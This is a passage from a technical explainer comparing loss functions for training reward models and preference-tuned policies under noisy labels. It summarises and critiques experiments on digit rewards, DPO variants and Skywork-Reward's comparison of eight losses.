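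The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the KL divergence either. The divergence is at most log n - (n - 1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2 and about 5 for n = 405. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses this bound to relate best-of-n to RLHF. A developer who trains with the ramp or sigmoid loss can therefore limit the divergence by choosing n, without knowing the scale of the rewards.

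Soft best-of-n loses this advantage because it chooses one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward divided by a temperature. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that its expected reward approaches that of the best RLHF policy as n grows. Soft best-of-n therefore depends on the gaps between rewards in the same way as that policy.

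Some tests of reward models also measure more than the order of responses. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Unlike a symmetric loss, the logistic loss pulls two equally popular answers toward the same reward.

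### Uses that need magnitudes

Developers often add or average several rewards, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two responses. Raters prefer the first to a reference response 90% of the time on each quality. They prefer the second to the reference 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The log-odds add up to 4.39 for each response, so both get the same summed reward.

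If the harmlessness reward were on twice the correct scale, the second response's total reward would be 2.4 higher than the first's. With β = 1, the policy would multiply the second response's probability relative to the first's by 11, even though both reward models still order every response correctly. Tuning β can't correct this, because β divides the sum of the two rewards and doesn't change their relative weights.

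Averaging can also slow training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that averaging imperfectly correlated rewards reduces the variance. For example, if two rewards each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75. A poor component can also make the combined reward worse. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that best-of-n selection did worse when they combined a Bradley-Terry reward with a weaker model that scored separate qualities than when they used the Bradley-Terry reward alone.

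Wang and colleagues argue that even correct log-odds aren't the best quantity to maximise. If one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, people would barely notice the difference, but training on the log-odds with β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by 10. Wang and colleagues instead maximise the log-probability of beating the reference response, which reduces the factor to 1.01. Summing these log-probabilities also favours the balanced response in the earlier example by a factor of about 1.8.

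They subtract the reference response's reward before applying this transformation because Bradley-Terry rewards can shift by a different constant on each prompt. This removes the shift but doesn't correct the scale. With the sigmoid and ramp losses, no fixed multiplier turns the reward differences into log-odds.

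## What have experiments comparing the losses found?

Most of the theory describes exact minima of the expected loss, which training on a limited number of labels doesn't reach, so researchers have also compared the losses by experiment. In most of these comparisons, the sigmoid and ramp losses performed better than the logistic loss when many labels were wrong. But the large differences appeared in small image networks, and a comparison on a large reward model found only small differences between most losses.

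### Small networks with corrupted labels

In 2019, Charoenphakdee and colleagues compared losses on ordinary classification tasks. They trained a network with one hidden layer on each of nine small datasets, using 500 examples labelled positive and 500 labelled negative. They corrupted the training labels by mixing the two classes. In the worst setting, 35% of the examples labelled positive were really negative and 45% of those labelled negative were really positive, so 40% of all training labels were wrong. The test labels were correct. The researchers also trained convolutional networks to separate odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset.

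The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. The figures for the small datasets are averages of the nine published results.

| Loss | Small datasets, correct labels | Small datasets, 40% wrong | MNIST, correct labels | MNIST, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.3 | 72.6 | 99.1 | 64.0 |
| Hinge | 89.0 | 73.7 | 99.0 | 63.7 |
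| Squared | 89.1 | 67.1 | 98.4 | 73.0 |
| Savage | 89.2 | 70.7 | 99.0 | 63.9 |
| Sigmoid | 87.9 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 83.1 |
| Unhinged | 84.7 | 81.3 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Barrier hinge | 86.2 | 81.3 | 97.8 | 92.8 |

With correct labels, the sigmoid loss was about 1 point behind the logistic loss on the small datasets. With 40% of the labels wrong, it was 7 points ahead on them and 19 points ahead on MNIST. The advantage varied between datasets and was only 1 point on phoneme.

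Charoenphakdee and colleagues included the Savage loss, which is bounded but not symmetric, to check whether symmetry matters or whether any bounded loss would work. It did no better than the logistic loss on corrupted labels, so limiting how much a wrong label can add to the total loss was not enough in these tests.

The unhinged loss did well with one hidden layer, but a convolutional network trained with it on MNIST did no better than guessing, even when every label was correct. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that the loss's lack of a lower bound may be the reason. The barrier hinge loss, which adds a steep penalty on large scores to the unhinged loss, reached 97.8% on the same task, which supports this explanation.

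A second set of runs is closer to reward modelling, because it applied each loss to the difference between two examples' scores and measured the AUC. In the worst setting, about half the training pairs contained two examples of the same class, and 31% of the others were in the wrong order. On MNIST, the sigmoid loss reached an AUC of 92.2% and the logistic loss 68.6%. The Savage loss, which is bounded but not symmetric, did almost as well as the sigmoid loss, with an AUC of 90.6%.

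The sigmoid loss no longer had an advantage on colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its AUC averaged 64.6% across nine tasks, each separating aeroplanes from one other class, compared with 63.7% for the logistic loss and 90.6% for the barrier hinge loss. When the networks scored photographs one at a time instead, balanced accuracy averaged 80.1% with the sigmoid loss and 59.5% with the logistic loss.

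The theory of symmetric losses doesn't predict this result, since the sigmoid loss is symmetric everywhere and the barrier hinge loss is symmetric only within a limited range. Memorisation may explain it, because symmetry doesn't stop a network from learning the wrong labels in its training set. In the task with aeroplanes and horses, AUC fell as training continued with the sigmoid loss, but not with the barrier hinge loss.

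### Rewards for handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues turned MNIST into a preference task. The true reward of an image is its digit, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so a 3 beats a 2 in 73% of comparisons and a 7 beats a 2 in 99%. They used 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, and no pair contained the same digit twice. They trained a convolutional network for 100 passes through the data to give each image a reward, clipped to between -20 and 20. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the network gives the larger digit the higher reward.

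The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over five training runs. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the expected share of training labels that favour the larger digit if all digits are equally common.

| Flips | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Ramp | Labels favouring the larger digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
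| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.9 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 66.6 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 58.3 |

With 30% of labels flipped, the ramp loss leads the logistic loss by 16 points. Chance can't account for this gap, because the standard deviation between runs was at most 2.0 points for every loss and flip rate except the sigmoid loss at 30%, where it was 3.0 points.

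Even without flips, about 8.6% of the labels favour the smaller digit, because the Bradley-Terry model makes close comparisons uncertain. Nearly nine in ten of these labels come from pairs whose digits differ by 1 or 2. The row without flips therefore shows how the losses perform under ordinary disagreement rather than on perfect labels.

The logistic loss did much worse than one would predict from its expected risk. Flips never change which digit in a pair wins more often, and all the pairs are about equally common, so the rewards that minimise the expected logistic loss put all ten digits in the right order at every flip rate tested. The dataset is also large enough to show this order, with about 220 examples of each of the 45 digit pairs. A rough calculation suggests that a model with just one reward per digit would order nearly all the pairs correctly with 30% flips.

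The network could instead give every image its own reward, and 100 passes gave it time to learn individual labels. The accuracies of the logistic and hinge losses stay within about 2 percentage points of the share of labels that favour the larger digit, which would be unlikely if the networks had learned only the general pattern. Nishimori and colleagues report no training accuracies that could confirm that the networks learned individual labels.

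On this reading, the sigmoid and ramp losses did better because they memorised fewer wrong labels. Their weak gradients on badly misordered pairs are the likely cause. Symmetry alone can't explain this, because the unhinged loss is also symmetric and fell from 77.7% to 61.6%.

The unhinged loss's low accuracy without flips probably has a different cause. With clipped rewards, its exact minimum has only two reward values, which gives an expected accuracy of 77.8%. Flips shrink the Borda scores without changing their signs, so the expected accuracy should be 77.8% at every flip rate. The measured accuracy is close to this at 10% flips but far below it at 40%, so something else, probably memorisation, also reduced it there.

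It is not entirely clear how the test measured accuracy. If the test labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the training labels did, a perfect ranking would score only about 91.4%, and the ramp and sigmoid losses both come close to that on the unflipped data. Nishimori and colleagues describe the measure as predicting the larger digit, in which case a perfect ranking would score 100%. The losses rank in the same order under either reading, but under the Bradley-Terry reading the ramp and sigmoid losses had almost no room to improve on the unflipped data.

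### Policies trained on flipped preferences

Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses on language models by training policies directly on labelled pairs, as in DPO. They started from Meta's small Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct model and used two datasets. Anthropic HH contains dialogues that people labelled, and UltraFeedback Binarized contains responses that GPT-4 rated. They took 20,000 training pairs and 1,024 evaluation examples from each. They first trained the model to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it with each loss for one pass through the pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy's response was more helpful than a reference response.

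The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% | HH, no flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Robust DPO | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| ROPO loss | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
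| Ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 |
| Sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 |

On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's score by 4.8 points and the sigmoid loss's score by 2.6. The sigmoid loss ended 5.2 points ahead, but it was already 3.0 points ahead with no flipped labels, so more than half of its final lead didn't come from the added noise. The initial lead may be due to the mistakes and disagreement already present in real preference data, or to the settings used.

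Nishimori and colleagues used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss, and the best value differed between losses, so a different β might have given DPO a few more points. Nishimori and colleagues also reported only win rates, without the KL divergences that would show whether the sigmoid loss simply moved the policy further from the reference.

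The evidence for the ramp loss is weaker. On HH its score fell by 5.8 points, more than DPO's did, and with 40% flips it was level with all three DPO variants. Also, the published code subtracts the whole margin from 1/2, whereas the published formula subtracts half the margin. If the experiments used this code, the ramp loss effectively ran with β = 0.2 while the other methods ran with 0.1.

Robust DPO corrects the logistic loss for flipped labels. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate, but it never beat plain DPO by more than 0.1 points. This result may not count against the correction, because the formula printed in their paper adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it. If the experiment used that formula, it tested only a rescaled form of conservative DPO.

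The ROPO loss adds a small logistic term to the sigmoid loss. The full ROPO method also filters out suspect labels and samples new responses, but Nishimori and colleagues tested only the loss. On UltraFeedback, it was 0.4 points behind the sigmoid loss when no labels were flipped and 2.3 points behind when 40% were. The logistic term gives badly misordered pairs more influence. Under the ROPO loss, a pair with a margin of -5 has about 27% of the influence of a pair with a margin of 0, compared with less than 3% under the sigmoid loss. That could explain why the ROPO loss lost more from the flips, although margins this large may be rare with β = 0.1.

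Each win rate is an average over ten random seeds, with standard deviations of about 1 to 2 points. With that much variation, a difference of roughly 1.2 points is statistically significant. However, the seeds varied only the responses sampled from a trained policy, not the training, so the significance tests could not have detected a 2-point difference between two training runs with the same loss.

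Flipped labels did far less damage to DPO here than to the logistic loss on digits, where flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy by 31.5 points. Win rates and accuracies aren't on the same scale, but the length of training probably matters too. The language model was trained on each pair once and the digit network 100 times, so the language model had much less chance to memorise wrong labels.

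### Eight losses on a large reward model

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared losses on a reward model of the kind that developers use in RLHF. They trained Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, on about 80,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often the better of two responses gets the higher reward. The overall score is the average of the scores in RewardBench's four categories.

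| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Logistic with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
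| Squared | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy on single responses | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The hinge and squared losses here use a target margin of m instead of 1. Changing m only rescales the rewards at the minimum, so the responses stay in the same order. The focal loss multiplies the logistic loss by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already orders correctly count for less.

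Liu and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss is the best overall, but its lead is small, and scores can also vary for other reasons. For example, the table includes a logistic loss with temperature, which divides the reward difference by a constant. The final layer can undo this by rescaling its rewards, so the versions with and without temperature have the same best ranking, yet their Chat scores differ by 1.5 points. The hinge loss trails the logistic loss by 1.7 points on Chat and 0.5 points on average, which is too little to show that it is worse.

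The squared loss has the lowest average score of the seven losses that use reward differences, but it beats the logistic loss on Safety and Reasoning. A developer who cared mainly about those categories would rank the squared loss above the logistic loss.

Only the cross-entropy loss clearly fails. It trains the model to give every chosen response a high reward and every rejected response a low one, without using the difference between their rewards. This is harder than ranking two responses to the same prompt, because a chosen response to one prompt may be worse than a rejected response to another.

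None of the seven losses compared throughout the literature on symmetric losses that has weak gradients on badly misordered pairs appears in the table by name, but the tempered logarithm is closely related to the sigmoid loss. Its formula is

(1 - s(z)^(1 - t)) / (1 - t),

where s is the logistic function. At t = 0 this is exactly the sigmoid loss, and as t approaches 1 it becomes the logistic loss. Liu and colleagues used a negative t, which weakens the gradient on badly misordered pairs even further. With t = -1, for example, a pair at a margin of -5 has about 1/2,800 of the influence of an undecided pair, compared with 1/38 under the sigmoid loss. The tempered logarithm had the highest Chat score but was 4 points behind the logistic loss on Chat Hard, which contains deliberately difficult pairs. Weak gradients may have prevented the model from learning from difficult examples, though a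 single result for one value of t can't establish this.

The training data also gave a noise-tolerant loss little opportunity to help. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, had labelled about 73% of the pairs by picking the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The two responses in such a pair usually differ clearly, and ArmoRM's labels contain no accidental misclicks, as human labels can. For one safety dataset, Liu and colleagues kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ordered correctly. This removed pairs with large negative margins, on which the losses differ most.

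About 5,000 of the training pairs also came from prompts that may match RewardBench questions. Liu and colleagues later removed these pairs, but the logistic scores in the comparison come from the model trained with them. The overlap probably didn't decide the ranking, because every loss had the same advantage and retraining the logistic model without those pairs raised its average to 94.3.

### Comparisons that change more than the loss

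Developers also train reward models by regression on ratings. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models with both approaches. The two approaches differ in several ways besides the loss, so the results don't isolate the effect of choosing the logistic or the squared loss.

Ahrabian and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry models on binary preferences for one pass through the data. They trained the regression models for two passes on ratings of separate qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and then searched for the weights that best combined these ratings into one reward. The regression loss is a squared error on one response's ratings, whereas the squared loss for preference labels is an error on the difference between two rewards. A rating also records how good a response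 is, which a binary label does not. If one approach did better, the reason could be the labels, the length of training or the combining step.

The study gives better evidence of how much the loss matters compared with other choices. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. Training on example conversations before reward modelling raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 72.9 to 84.2. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the average scores of all the losses that use reward differences were within 1.5 points of each other. The two studies used different data, and Liu and colleagues' scores were close to the top of the scale, where differences tend to be small. Even so, the choice of base model can matter more than the choice between the logistic, hinge and squared losses.

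### Losses without a fair test

The table shows where each of the seven losses has been tried on preferences, in these experiments and in earlier policy experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues.

| Loss | Digit reward model | Language reward model | Policy trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hinge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Squared | No | Yes | Yes |
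| Exponential | No | No | Yes |
| Sigmoid | Yes | Only a relative, the tempered logarithm | Yes |
| Unhinged | Yes | No | No |
| Ramp | Yes | No | Yes |

The exponential loss has the least evidence as a loss for reward models. Charoenphakdee and colleagues list it among the losses they compared but give no results for it. Tang and colleagues trained policies with it, and Zhou and colleagues used it as a baseline for a capped version of it, but neither group fitted a separate reward model. The exponential loss has very large gradients on misordered pairs, which suggests that it would do badly with flipped labels, but none of these studies measured this.

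The sigmoid and ramp losses did well on noisy digits and, less clearly, in policy training, but these studies didn't use either loss to fit a language reward model. Liu and colleagues fitted such a model with several losses but didn't flip any labels. These experiments therefore don't show whether the 16-point advantage on digits would hold for a large reward model trained on each pair only once or twice.

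A fair comparison would require tuning each loss separately. At a margin of zero, the slope of the exponential loss is twice that of the logistic loss and four times that of the sigmoid loss, and these ratios change as the margins grow, so one learning rate is unlikely to suit all three. Ahrabian and colleagues tried ten learning rates for every base model and, for the Bradley-Terry models, kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. The same procedure would work for comparing losses, even with symmetric noise in the validation labels, because such noise lowers every model's expected accuracy without changing which model has the highest. It would also stop training before a network had memorised many wrong labels, which might remove much of the logistic loss's disadvantage on the digits.
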